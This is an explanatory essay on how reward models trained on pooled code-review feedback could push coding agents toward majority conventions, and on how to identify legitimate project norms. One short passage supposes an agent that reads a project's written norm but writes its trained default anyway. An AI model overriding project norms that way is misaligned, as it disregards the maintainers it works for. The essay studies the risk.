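# Reward models trained on pooled code review and the norms of individual projects

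## How review feedback from many projects becomes one quality score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a piece of work is. Companies that build AI coding agents (programs that take a request in plain language, read a project's code and edit it) use these scores in training. The agent writes code, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring code more likely next time. Code review, the feedback programmers give on each other's changes, is an obvious source of training data. Reward models need a lot of data, so it makes sense to pool reviews from many projects. But projects disagree about what good code looks like, sometimes for good reasons. A reward model trained on the pooled reviews may treat the most common convention as a sign of quality, and an agent trained on its scores may then use that convention in projects that had decided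 against it.

### Repositories, pull requests and reviews

A software project keeps its code, and the history of every change to it, in a repository. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes are usually reviewed. A developer edits a local copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. Reviewers, who are often the maintainers with authority to accept changes, comment on the proposal. The author revises and resubmits until the reviewers approve the change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also call the process notably subjective, because the reviewers' experience and their relations with the author both affect the outcome.

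Most established projects have automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. These tests can do only part of the checking, because a change can pass all of them and still duplicate an existing function or handle a problem differently from the rest of the project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures this gap directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions by running tests. Even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of those changes had faults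 that the tests missed, and others failed on what METR classes as code quality, which includes bad style and ignoring the repository's standards. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to answer a reviewer, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

In the same study, maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers therefore disagreed with their own project's earlier decision about a third of the time. They were working on old issues and without some of their usual tools, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some of the conflict in any pool of reviews will still be noise of this sort, unrelated to differences between projects.

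*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that tests could not have caught. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, in which maintainers of 36 open-source repositories define what counts as mergeable in their own projects. One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and asks that the code use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but the change fails the grading criteria because it relies on the function always writing to standard error, which a later edit could change. Newer models do better on the benchmark overall. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports a score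 of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5 on the larger task set of version 1.1. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### From an objection to a preference pair

Ben Sghaier and colleagues give a small example that can stand in for thousands of others. A Python function looks up a user in a database. If it finds a record it returns the record, and otherwise it returns an empty dictionary. The author has spent five lines on this. Suppose a reviewer objects that the code is needlessly complicated, and the author replaces the five lines with one:

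```python
return database.get_user(user_id) or {}
```

The repository's history now contains two versions of code for the same task, and a reason to think that the reviewer liked the second one better. Together with the label "second better than first", they form a preference pair. Nobody asked the reviewer to rate anything. The label rests on the assumption that a revision made in answer to an objection is an improvement, which is usually reasonable, though an author may also have changed other things in the same revision. Merge decisions can supply labels too, for instance when a project rejects one attempt at a task and merges another. (Ben Sghaier and colleagues use their data for something else: their system writes review comments, and their reward scores the comments.)

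### From pairs to a score

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(a) for the score that the reward model gives to version a, and r(b) for the score of version b. Then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

The chance that a reviewer prefers a to b depends only on a's score minus b's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a leads by 1 point, 88% when a leads by 2, and 27% when a trails by 1.

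Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the choices reviewers made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and training reduces the average penalty across pairs. If reviewers preferred a but the model scores it 1 point below b, the penalty is 1.31. If training raises a to 1 point above b, the penalty falls to 0.31.

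The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also has no term for the project, so a reward model that reads only the code gives identical code the same score whichever project it came from. When projects disagree, the fitted score is a compromise that depends on how many pairs each side supplied. A builder can add repository context to the input, such as surrounding code, documents and settings, which at least in principle lets the score differ between projects.

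### From a score to a coding agent

The model that writes the code goes by the name of policy. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a compact account of how a company trains one by reinforcement learning. Cursor makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. The procedure picks a problem, lets the agent attempt it several times, and changes the model's weights according to the quality of the solutions. Most such procedures also hold the policy near its starting point. In a common form they maximise

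$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the first term is the average reward, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have drifted apart in what they write. Beta sets the price of drifting. With a small beta, the reward can change the policy a great deal.

The way rewards are normalized can amplify a small style preference. A common method scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. According to its report, Cursor leaves out the division because it hugely magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in the group is equally correct. In a hypothetical group where two attempts pass the tests and two fail, the method turns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all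 four attempts pass and differ only slightly in style, with rewards of 1.01, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the results are the same, so the style difference affects the policy as strongly as the difference between working and broken code did.

Learned scores are already used in this kind of training. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a reward model that scores the whole record of an agent's work on a task without running any tests. Its training labels came from tests, with YES for attempts that resolved the issue and NO for those that did not. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO. It follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula but compares two answers about one attempt instead of two pieces of code. During reinforcement learning, a solution that resolved the issue received 1 plus its score, which lies between 0 and 1, and a finished solution that did not resolve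 it received only the score. Training with this combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for training on test results alone.

Under that arrangement, a failing solution can never outrank a working one, and the learned score determines the ranking among working solutions. SWE-RM's labels come from tests, so they shouldn't bias it towards any one project's style. But if a reward model trained on pooled reviews were used instead, the pool's conventions would determine which working solution ranks highest.

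Shum and colleagues also found that how well a reward model picks the best of many attempts does not reliably show whether it will work for training. Two of their early reward models were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, but training against one went smoothly while training against the other collapsed. The second was worse at separating resolved from unresolved attempts overall, and its scores were a less reliable guide to the chance of success.

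### What developers have said they train for

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, the model behind the first release of its Codex cloud agent. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that closely mirrors "human style and PR [pull request] preferences", but did not specify which humans or whose pull requests it meant.

Four months later, in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI told users of the next model, GPT-5-Codex, that they could ask for what they need "without writing long instructions on style or code cleanliness". It also said the model is better at following AGENTS.md, a file in which a project writes down its instructions for coding agents. A model that needs no style instructions has a default style, which it can depart from where AGENTS.md requires something different. If a project has a norm that nobody has written down,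 the model may apply its default instead. OpenAI added that Codex now reviews the vast majority of the company's own pull requests. If that becomes common elsewhere, future pools of review feedback will contain a good deal of feedback from models shaped by earlier feedback.

Comparable statements from 2026 come mostly from Cursor. Its report on Composer 2 says the reward covers "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles", with auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor trained for style more directly in the next version, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Where the model has done something undesirable, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, checks what the model would have written with the hint, and trains it to write that without the hint. Cursor used this method for coding style, among other behaviours. This moves a style instruction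 from the prompt into the weights, where users of the finished model cannot read it.

Cosine, a smaller vendor, combines correctness with a quality grade. It grades changes in the context of the surrounding codebase to catch those that break established patterns. The grade can therefore reflect a project's own norms more closely, though how closely depends on how the grader uses the codebase.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects real users' reactions to Composer, aggregates them into a reward and can release an updated model every five hours. Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to organizations whose coding patterns "differ from the general distribution".

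An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether a company uses one pooled reward model, or whether the problem exists in any product on sale. "Software engineering principles" could mean a reward model trained on reviews from thousands of repositories, a list of rules that a few engineers wrote, or a second language model with a prompt.

### One hundred projects and two ways to handle an error

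An invented example makes the problem concrete. Take 100 projects that differ in one norm only, namely what code should do when an operation fails. In 80 of them, reviewers want the program to catch the error, log it and carry on with a fallback value. In the other 20, they want the program to stop at once. Real programmers hold both views, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the same pair of styles, which it calls defensive and offensive error handling, as a choice that a model makes when it writes Python. For a program that converts currencies, they might look like this:

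```python
# The 80 projects: catch, log, fall back
try:
    rate = load_rate(currency)
except RateError:
    log.warning("no rate for %s, using 1.0", currency)
    rate = 1.0

# The 20 projects: stop at once
rate = load_rate(currency)   # a RateError ends the program
```

On a travel website that shows rough prices, the first version keeps the page up and does little harm. In a program that sends invoices, it bills a customer at an exchange rate of 1.0 and leaves one line in a log file. Reviewers in the 80 projects ask authors to add the handler, and reviewers in the 20 ask authors to remove it, so the pool contains nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. The tidy one-line database lookup from earlier and the five lines it replaced would both fail review in the 20, because both return an empty dictionary when the user does not exist.

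People who worry about pooled reward models suspect two harms. The first is override, in which an agent working in one of the 20 projects has seen the norm, perhaps in a contributor guide or next to the code it is editing, but writes the fallback anyway because training has rewarded fallbacks. An agent that never found the norm may produce the same code, but that is an omission, and the remedy is better information.

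The second suspected harm is homogenization, a fall in the differences of style between projects. This can happen without agents openly breaking any project's rules. If agents use their default style wherever a project has no written rule, and maintainers accept most of it, then after some years the 20 projects may look much like the 80. Naming styles may already be converging in this way. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) describes a decline in their overall diversity on GitHub. That decline could have many causes, and it does not show that reward models are responsible. Convergence is also not always a loss, since some minority habits are bad ones.

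No published study appears to have trained a reward model on pooled review feedback and then measured what happened to minority norms. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorted the rewards into five types: test execution, coverage, similarity to a reference, retrieval quality, and learned preference. Fit with a project's own norms is not among them. Learned preference could include it, but the qualities they list under that type are general ones, such as usefulness and readability.

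The most closely related work has different aims. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) includes a reward model that judges the quality of code reviews. Its accuracy was 75.0% with context information and 74.3% without it, so a reward model can apparently do about as well on average while making little use of context. The benchmark does not report accuracy for projects with unusual norms, where context ought to matter most. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) checks whether agents' solutions to 121 tasks follow the repository's norms, including norms that the task description leaves out. Agents complied more often when they received organized guidance on those norms. The study involves no reward model, so it cannot show whether training on pooled feedback had made the agents less likely to comply.

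## Deciding which local practices are legitimate norms

To show that a reward model penalizes a project's norms, we first have to establish what those norms are. Suppose that 30 functions leave errors unhandled in one of the 20 projects whose programs stop when an operation fails. The functions would look the same whether this was the maintainers' choice, the habit of one programmer who wrote them all without considering errors, a mistake the maintainers know about and would like someone to fix, or a leftover from a requirement the project has since dropped.

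Norms differ from other local practices in how the maintainers would respond today to a change that does things another way. If the practice is a norm, they ask the author to redo the change. If it is a habit, they merge the change without comment. If it is a mistake or a leftover, they may well prefer the new version.

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis et al., 2014) describes a project's conventions as a consensus that emerges from many programmers' separate choices. That is a good reason to look for norms in the code as well as in the documents. But counting how often programmers follow a practice cannot show whether they would insist on it.

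### Stating the norm precisely

Many disputes about norms come from stating them too loosely. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, which presents a system called RepoNorm, gives a definition in four parts:

$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

Here r is the rule, s the files it governs, c the condition under which it applies, and e any exceptions. For example, a contributor guide might say "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a Python testing tool). The rule is to use pytest, the files are those in the test directory, the condition is that somebody is adding a test, and there are no exceptions. A reviewer who demanded that an author convert the old tests too would go beyond the norm.

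Each norm also has one of three strengths. It is *required* if the project demands it or enforces it through configuration, *recommended* if the project explicitly advises it, and *observed* if the only support is a consistent pattern in the code.

Observed norms are the hardest to state because somebody has to guess the rule from examples. The paper gives an example from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Jinja's filters are functions that transform a value inside a template. The filter `first` returns the first item of a list, and `random` returns a random one. If the list is empty, both return an "undefined" value that stands for a missing result. This suggests a rule that every filter that turns a sequence into a single value returns "undefined" when the sequence is empty.

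The filters `last`, `min` and `max` follow the rule, but `sum` and `join` do not. For an empty list, `sum` correctly returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` correctly returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore limits the rule to filters that *select* an element from their input, which excludes `sum` and `join`.

The narrower rule for Jinja is convincing because its boundary makes sense apart from the exceptions it removes. A filter that picks an item has nothing to pick from an empty list, whereas the total of no numbers is zero. Simply excluding whatever contradicts a rule, as in "all filters except `sum` and `join`", could rescue any bad rule. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their agreement reflects one decision by one programmer, and the five filters are slightly weaker evidence than five independent decisions would be. The developers also kept the same behaviour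 when they moved a version of `first` for asynchronous code into the same file as the ordinary one, which adds some support.

### A procedure

To decide whether a local practice is a norm:

1. Write it down in the four parts and search for counterexamples. Narrow the rule if the counterexamples have something relevant in common. If they are scattered about at random, there is probably no norm.
2. Look for a statement of it in the contributor guide, the configuration files and the project's recorded decisions. Without one, the norm is observed at best.
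3. Count independent support. Copied code, shared helpers and thirty functions by the same author each count once.
4. Read recent reviews and the history. Check whether reviewers still ask for the practice, how many of them do, and whether the project has withdrawn the rule.
5. Find the reason, and check that it still holds.

Step 4 requires checking more than one review. METR's study showed that maintainers often disagree with their own project's earlier decisions, so a single objection may be only that reviewer's view on that day. Software can do much of the searching, but it makes errors. RepoNorm, for example, had a precision of 86% on a sample of the norms it produced.

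A practice that lacks a reason at step 5 may still be a legitimate norm. In *Style Guides and Rules*, an account of how Google governs its code, Schwartz sorts the company's rules into those that avoid dangers, those that enforce best practices and those that ensure consistency. For consistency rules, such as how many spaces to indent, one answer usually has no measurable benefit over another, and the value comes from having chosen one. For the other kinds, Google tries to record the pros and cons it weighed so that engineers can notice when the circumstances behind a rule have changed.

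### Norms from four projects

Programmers have long distrusted `goto`, a command that jumps to another place in the code, because heavy use of it makes programs hard to follow. According to Schwartz, Google's C++ guide doesn't even bother to forbid it, since C++ programmers already tend to avoid it. The *Linux kernel coding style* recommends it for one purpose. A kernel function often acquires several resources, such as blocks of memory, and has to release them whichever way it ends:

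```c
buffer = kmalloc(SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
if (!buffer)
        return -ENOMEM;          /* nothing to release yet */

if (device_busy) {
        result = -EBUSY;
        goto out_free_buffer;    /* release the buffer first */
}
/* ... normal work ... */

out_free_buffer:
        kfree(buffer);
        return result;
```

The kernel developers give four reasons for using `goto` to jump to cleanup code. It is easy to follow, it reduces nesting, it prevents the errors that occur when somebody changes one exit and forgets the others, and (with a winking face) it saves the compiler some work. They also warn of a bug that can result, in which a single cleanup block tries to release something the function never acquired. To fix it, they use a separate label for each stage of the cleanup.

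The guide also tells programmers to return directly when there is nothing to clean up, as the example does near the top. Dan Carpenter, a kernel developer, added that sentence because newcomers had read the guide as allowing only one `return` per function. He partly blamed other projects, where one `return` per function is an actual rule. So these newcomers had carried a convention from elsewhere into a project that didn't have it, which is what people fear a pooled reward model will do.

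Google's ban on C++ exceptions is also about errors. When a function throws an exception, it stops, and control passes to a handler that may be many function calls away. Most modern languages work this way, and Google concedes in its C++ style guide that the benefits of exceptions outweigh the drawbacks, especially in new projects. Google bans them because most of its existing C++ code isn't prepared for them. A programmer who adds a `throw` to an old function has to examine every function that calls it, directly or indirectly, since any of them might stop halfway and leave something in a bad state. Google calls its reasons practical, and adds that things would "probably be different if we had to do it all over again". The ban also covers Google's open-source projects, because Google wants to use them internally, but Windows code is exempt. In ChromiumOS, Google's operating system for laptops,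 the build disables exceptions by default, and a package that needs them has to go on an allow-list, as Chromium's *C++ exception support* explains.

*TIGER STYLE*, as it stood in October 2023, requires the code of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, to average at least two assertions per function. An assertion states something that must be true at a given point, and the program stops if it is false. Because the rule sets an average, a function with one assertion or none may be acceptable, and nobody can tell whether a change breaks the rule without looking at the rest of the code. The document's reason for the rule is that a function must not operate on data it has not checked. TigerBeetle's *Safety* explains that the project is so strict because the database is meant to be the system of record for transfers of real value, and that the style is modeled on ten NASA rules for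 critical software. The same density of assertions would be clutter in a prototype that will be thrown away next week.

The kernel developers ask for short local names, such as `i` for a loop counter, and consider `loop_counter` unproductive where nobody could misunderstand `i`. They want global functions to have descriptive names, such as `count_active_users()` instead of `cntusr()`. A reader can see every use of a local variable on one screen, but may meet a global function far from its definition. A grader that rewards descriptive names everywhere would follow this norm for global functions but violate it for local variables.

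The Django project asks contributors to its web framework to write `assertIs(value, True)` in tests instead of the simpler `assertTrue(value)`. Python counts many values as true, including any non-empty text. If a function that should return `True` returns the text `"no"` by mistake, `assertTrue` passes and `assertIs` fails. Django's *Coding style* briefly gives this reason. When somebody asked for the tutorial to use `assertTrue`, the maintainer felixxm closed the request and pointed to the written reason (felixxm (2020), in *Use .assertTrue instead of .assertIs(..., True) in the unit testing section*).

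In April 2020, Django's Technical Board decided against adding type annotations to the project's own code "at the current time", as Gibson (2020) announced in *Technical Board statement on type hints for Django*. Type annotations are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a function takes and returns, and separate programs can check them. The board thought that Python's typing tools were still unstable and that correct annotations were hard to write and review. It also found that Django's very dynamic code often made them unreadable. In the same discussion, Aymeric Augustin, who maintained a much smaller library, websockets, reported that annotating it had forced many other changes and hadn't, as far as Augustin could remember, caught an interesting bug. The board did accept a small change that helped an outside project supply annotations separately. It also promised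 to re-evaluate, so anyone relying on the decision should check for a newer one. Django's general style page doesn't mention annotations, and a contributor in *Type annotations in Django's tests?* had to ask whether the practice covered test files too.

Written out in four parts, with a strength that follows each project's wording, the norms look like this:

| Rule | Files | Condition | Exceptions | Strength |
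|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to shared cleanup code | Linux kernel C code | Several exits need the same cleanup | None stated | Recommended |
| Short local names | Linux kernel C code | Nobody could misread the short name | None stated | Recommended |
| No C++ exceptions | Google's C++ code, including open source | Always | Windows code | Required |
| At least two assertions per function on average | All TigerBeetle code | Always | None stated | Required |
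| `assertIs` for true/false values | Django's tests | The test checks a true/false value | None stated | Required |
| No inline type annotations | Django's package code; tests unclear | As of April 2020 | Small changes that help outside typing projects | Required |

### Comments in the Linux networking code

The procedure gets harder to apply when the evidence conflicts. A long dispute in the Linux kernel, over nothing weightier than the first line of a comment, contains three of the awkward cases. The kernel's general style leaves that line almost empty, while the networking code starts the text on it:

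```c
/*
 * General kernel style.
 */

/* Networking style, with text
 * on the first line.
 */
```

In February 2012 Joe Perches told David Miller, who maintained the networking code, that Miller's comment style was not in the kernel's guide and that Miller was "a bit of an outlier". Miller (2012) asked whether Perches thought the style was better or worse, and suggested that if it was better, Perches should submit a patch to change it for everyone. A newcomer could not then have found Miller's rule in writing, and it seemed to depend on one reviewer.

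A norm enforced by one reviewer still binds contributors if that reviewer decides what the project merges. But it is weak evidence of what the project's maintainers want, and it may disappear when the reviewer leaves. A cautious approach is to classify it as "observed", and only for the files that person reviews, until other maintainers adopt it or someone writes it down. Both happened with the Linux kernel's networking comment style. In September 2012, *CodingStyle: Add networking specific block comment style* (Perches, 2012) added the style to the kernel's style guide, which made it a recommended norm, though the guide called it "non-standard". In 2016 Herbert Xu, who maintained the kernel's cryptography code, rejected a patch for departing from the style. Torvalds (2016), the kernel's founder, replied to Xu that the style was "brain-damaged" and asked the developers to get rid of it, but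 they kept it for eight more years.

In 2020 a contributor, Aditya Srivastava, counted how often the code followed the networking rule for block comments. Bulwahn discussed the results in *checkpatch: add fix option for NETWORKING_BLOCK_COMMENT_STYLE* (2020). Among the network drivers, 147,961 lines followed the networking style and 14,695 did not, a ratio of about ten to one. In the core networking directory the ratio was six to one. But the subdirectory `net/ax25` had 103 cases of the general style and none of the networking style, and `net/netfilter` was split 125 to 87 in favour of the general style. Bulwahn thought that much depended on the code's history and on who maintained it, and suggested asking the people who maintain the larger areas to adjust the rule for their own directories.

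That is a sensible way to treat an inconsistent codebase. The directories show several local norms and some places with none, although the total suggests one strong norm with many violations. The code in `net/netfilter` gives a reviewer, or a reward model, no grounds for preferring either style.

The project dropped the rule in August 2024. Berg (2024), in *net: drop special comment style*, deleted it from two documents and from the program that checks new patches, which now accepts both styles. Miller applied the patch, which removed 39 lines of rules and checks but left existing comments alone. Anyone who infers norms by counting comments will therefore still find strong evidence for the old rule. This is why the history matters at step 4, most of all for norms that maintainers want to abandon, because old code changes slowly. Projects differ on what contributors should do in the meantime.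 Django asks them to respect the surrounding code as a primary goal, while the kernel's networking maintainers want new code to follow the latest guidelines even in old files.

One person's preference can also become a norm openly. The kernel now has *Scope-based Cleanup Helpers*, which release a resource automatically at the end of a block of code and are an alternative to the `goto` pattern. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wrote guidance that accepts one of them, `guard()`, in functions of up to 20 lines (kuba (2024), in *docs: netdev: document guidance on cleanup.h*). He admitted that the limit was "a bit of my own invention", invited disagreement and expected the maintainers to revisit it. Other developers approved the text and another maintainer merged it. The norm is legitimate even though the number is arbitrary, because contributors can find it and know where to object.

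### A consistent practice that is insecure

The procedure can establish that a norm exists, but not whether the norm deserves protection. Suppose a project builds all 40 of its database queries by pasting the user's text straight into the command. Several programmers wrote them, recent reviews ask for more of the same, and there are no counterexamples. This practice easily passes most of the procedure, but it is a well-known security hole. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command into the search box may be able to read or delete other people's records.

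An outside checklist isn't always enough to decide whether a local practice is legitimate. The database TigerBeetle has no permission system, and it uses io_uring, a Linux feature that administrators have disabled on some systems because of past security holes. It would fail a checklist for public websites on both counts. TigerBeetle's defence is that the database has to run in a trusted environment, where the application controls access, and that it handles only fixed-size integers and never text from users. The defence is valid only as long as that is true. If somebody connected the database directly to the internet, the missing permission system would be an ordinary vulnerability.

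### Is common practice evidence of quality?

A defender of pooled feedback could accept all of this and still think that the majority is usually right. The argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose that one of two practices is better, and that each project independently picks the better one with probability p. The odds that a practice chosen by 80 projects out of 100 is the better one, starting from even odds, are

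$$\frac{p^{80}(1-p)^{20}}{p^{20}(1-p)^{80}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{60}$$

The odds are 11 to 1 if p is 0.51, meaning projects do barely better than a coin toss, and about 37 billion to 1 if p is 0.6. One team's opinion that it knows better is weak evidence by comparison.

But projects don't choose independently, because they copy templates, tutorials and each other. If the 80 projects took their error handling from four tutorials and the other 20 took theirs from one, the exponent is 3 instead of 60, and the odds fall to 1.1 to 1 or 3.4 to 1. The `min` and `max` example has the same problem on a smaller scale.

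A deeper problem is the assumption that one practice is better for all 100 projects. Suppose 15 of them handle money and all stop immediately when an operation fails. The vote among those projects is 15 to 0 against the majority convention, and the owner of another billing program should care about that vote rather than the whole pool's. Google's ban on exceptions is a similar case. Google agrees with the majority about new projects but says its existing code makes its own situation different, so more votes from projects without that code would not bear on its decision.

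This reply works only for a project that can name a constraint that undermines the usual reason for the common practice. "We have always done it this way" is not such a constraint. A start-up that copies Google's ban into an empty repository doesn't have one either, because it lacks the two decades of old code that justify the ban. Where a project has no constraint and no settled norm, common practice is a reasonable default. Schwartz expects that following widely accepted standards will usually be worthwhile in the long run, because code often ends up interacting with outside projects. Google's guide for the Go language mostly follows outside conventions.

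### When an outside standard should win

An objection to a local practice concerns correctness or security if the evidence for it would be an input that gives a wrong result, an attack that works, or data that the program loses. An outside standard can then override even a required norm, but the objector has to show that the failure can happen under the conditions in which the project's code runs. The objection to the pasted database queries meets this requirement, but the objection to TigerBeetle's missing permission system does not when TigerBeetle runs in a trusted environment.

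If no such evidence could settle the question, the project decides. Its required and recommended norms apply as written, observed norms apply within their scope, and common practice fills the gaps. When local norms conflict, Schwartz reports that Google starts with the file and works outwards, through the team and the larger project to the whole codebase. A project has less claim to decide when others bear the consequences. Google makes an exception for macros, for example, which are shorthand names that the compiler replaces with other code. A macro can clash with any other macro of the same name anywhere in the codebase, so Google requires a prefix even when omitting it would be consistent with the rest of the project.

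Some error-handling practices are legitimate local norms, and others are mistakes. A travel site's maintainers can choose to show a rough price or an error page, depending on which they think visitors would rather see. But issuing an invoice at an invented exchange rate of 1.0 is wrong, even if the contributor guide recommends it or all 100 projects do it.

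## Checking whose feedback the training data contains

A person can learn a project's norms from its contributor guide, configuration, code and years of reviews, but a reward model learns only from its training data. The builder has usually selected the code changes in that data by licence, language, date, size and apparent quality. Each of these filters can remove whole projects or only some of a project's norms.

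### How Themis turns commits into preferences

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) documents such a pipeline in unusual detail, including the search terms and prompts. Themis is a family of reward models that score code on five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

Paul and colleagues took commits (recorded changes) from GitHub's public archive that edit exactly one file in an openly licensed repository. The old and new versions of the file form a candidate pair, with the new one presumed better. Language models suggested search terms for each criterion. The researchers trained small classifiers on the commits that matched these terms and used the classifiers to find similar commits. They then kept only unreverted commits from merged pull requests, in repositories with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 issues. Several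 language models rated each change from 1 to 5 for how much it improved the code on the relevant criterion, and the researchers used the models' consensus to choose which changes to keep.

Each pair also needs a task that both versions answer. A language model wrote this task afterwards, for example in the style of a Stack Overflow question or a programming contest. It was instructed to write a task equally likely to lead a developer to either version. This keeps the task from revealing which version was preferred, but it also leaves out information about the project. The reward model gets a general programming task and one file, and has to infer any local norm from the file.

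The finished set has more than 350,000 code preference pairs. Just over a third of them, 126,586, come from commits. Most of the others come from code-search data, programming contests, synthetic security fixes and working code into which a model had inserted bugs, so they don't reflect the judgment of any project's reviewers.

The training data could not have included several of the norms in the previous section. All the training commits date from before March 2019, so they cannot reflect Django's decision of April 2020 against type annotations. The single-file rule excludes any commit that changes both code and tests kept in a separate file. The description of the raw data, *Themis-Git-Commits*, lists the accepted licences, which do not include version 2 of the GNU General Public License. The Linux kernel uses that licence, so its own commits, with their recommended use of `goto`, are missing.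 But the search terms for readability and maintainability include "remove goto", "pep8" (Python's official style guide) and "convention". These terms only supplied the classifiers' first examples, so they do not show how many commits of this kind ended up in the data.

Themis models can also take the criteria as text. In training, about 65% of the examples came with a description of one criterion, 20% with a list of them all and 15% with none. The description of readability and maintainability calls for "clear, descriptive names" and code that follows consistent style guidelines, but doesn't specify whose guidelines. On readability pairs, the model with 8 billion parameters was right 86.06% of the time when its prompt named that criterion, and 82.52% when the prompt listed them all. A version trained without any criteria was right 82.05% of the time. A short text can evidently change how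 a reward model scores code, but these results don't show whether it would work as well for one project's unusual norm.

### Readability scores on the Themis benchmark

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and ran existing reward models on it. A model is right when it scores the preferred version higher, so guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
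|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.67% | 46.36% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.76% | 65.78% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.69% | 75.45% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.27% | 87.59% |

Athene scored 75.45% on readability, the best result among the existing models. AceCodeRM, which specializes in code, did slightly worse than chance. A reward model may be unable to judge style even if it judges correctness well.

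These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, and 1,371 of its 1,499 readability pairs come from the same commit pipeline as the training data, though from other repositories and later years. Some of Themis's lead may therefore come from learning which changes the pipeline's language models classify as improvements. Themis-RM-32B got 186 readability pairs wrong, but the total doesn't show whether those errors were scattered at random or came mostly from projects with minority norms.

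### Would a panel of language models drop minority norms?

The models that rated the commits were given the old file, the new file and the commit message, but no contributor guide, configuration files or recorded decisions. Suppose one of the 20 projects that want programs to stop at an error deletes a fallback, with the message "remove fallback rate". To a rater that doesn't know the project, this looks like a loss of robustness, and the pair may well fail the filter. The opposite change, which adds a handler and a log line, looks like an improvement to the same rater.

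A modest bias grows when several models have to agree. Suppose that three models each approve 90% of the changes towards the majority convention and 60% of those towards the minority norm, and that a pair is kept only if all three approve it. If the models judge independently, 73% of the first group and 22% of the second are kept, which turns an 80/20 split into 93/7. If they always approve and reject the same pairs, the split becomes 86/14. The approval rates are invented, and real models would probably fall between these two cases.

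The damage may be smaller than this, because a whole file often shows how a project handles errors elsewhere, and a good commit message gives the reason for a change. The highest rating in Themis also requires a change to be specific to the code rather than one that would suit any codebase, which should help changes that depend on local knowledge. The loss of minority norms is an inference from how the filter works, and nobody appears to have measured it.

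A builder could check with fairly little work whether the filter removes more of the commits that enforce minority norms. The builder would collect commits that enforce known minority norms, such as those that replace `assertTrue` with `assertIs` in Django's tests, and a similar number that enforce common conventions, then run both groups through the filter and compare how many remain.

The same test would be useful for review comments, which builders have also begun to filter for quality. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) presents a framework for rating comments, because raw data contain uncivil, irrelevant and badly written ones. A comment like "We don't do that here" would probably be rated poorly as an explanation, but it is good evidence of a norm.

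### What comments and pull requests leave out

Busy projects supply far more feedback than quiet ones. Among the 4,225 industrial repositories in *CIDR* (2026), the median has one pull request and the mean is 75. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports an extreme case from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by coding agents. After two routine filters, 19,403 merged pull requests from 1,164 repositories remained. One repository supplied 39.3% of them, and the two largest together supplied 57.5%. Another 474 repositories supplied only one pull request each.

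The number of comments each repository contributes can change what a data set appears to show about reviewers. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 human review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, an average of 45 per repository. Of these, 6.5% named existing code outside the change under review. When Farrag weighted every repository equally, the figure fell to 4.7%. Farrag also compared these comments with ones on human-written pull requests, using at most 300 of the latter from any one repository so that heavily reviewed projects would not dominate.

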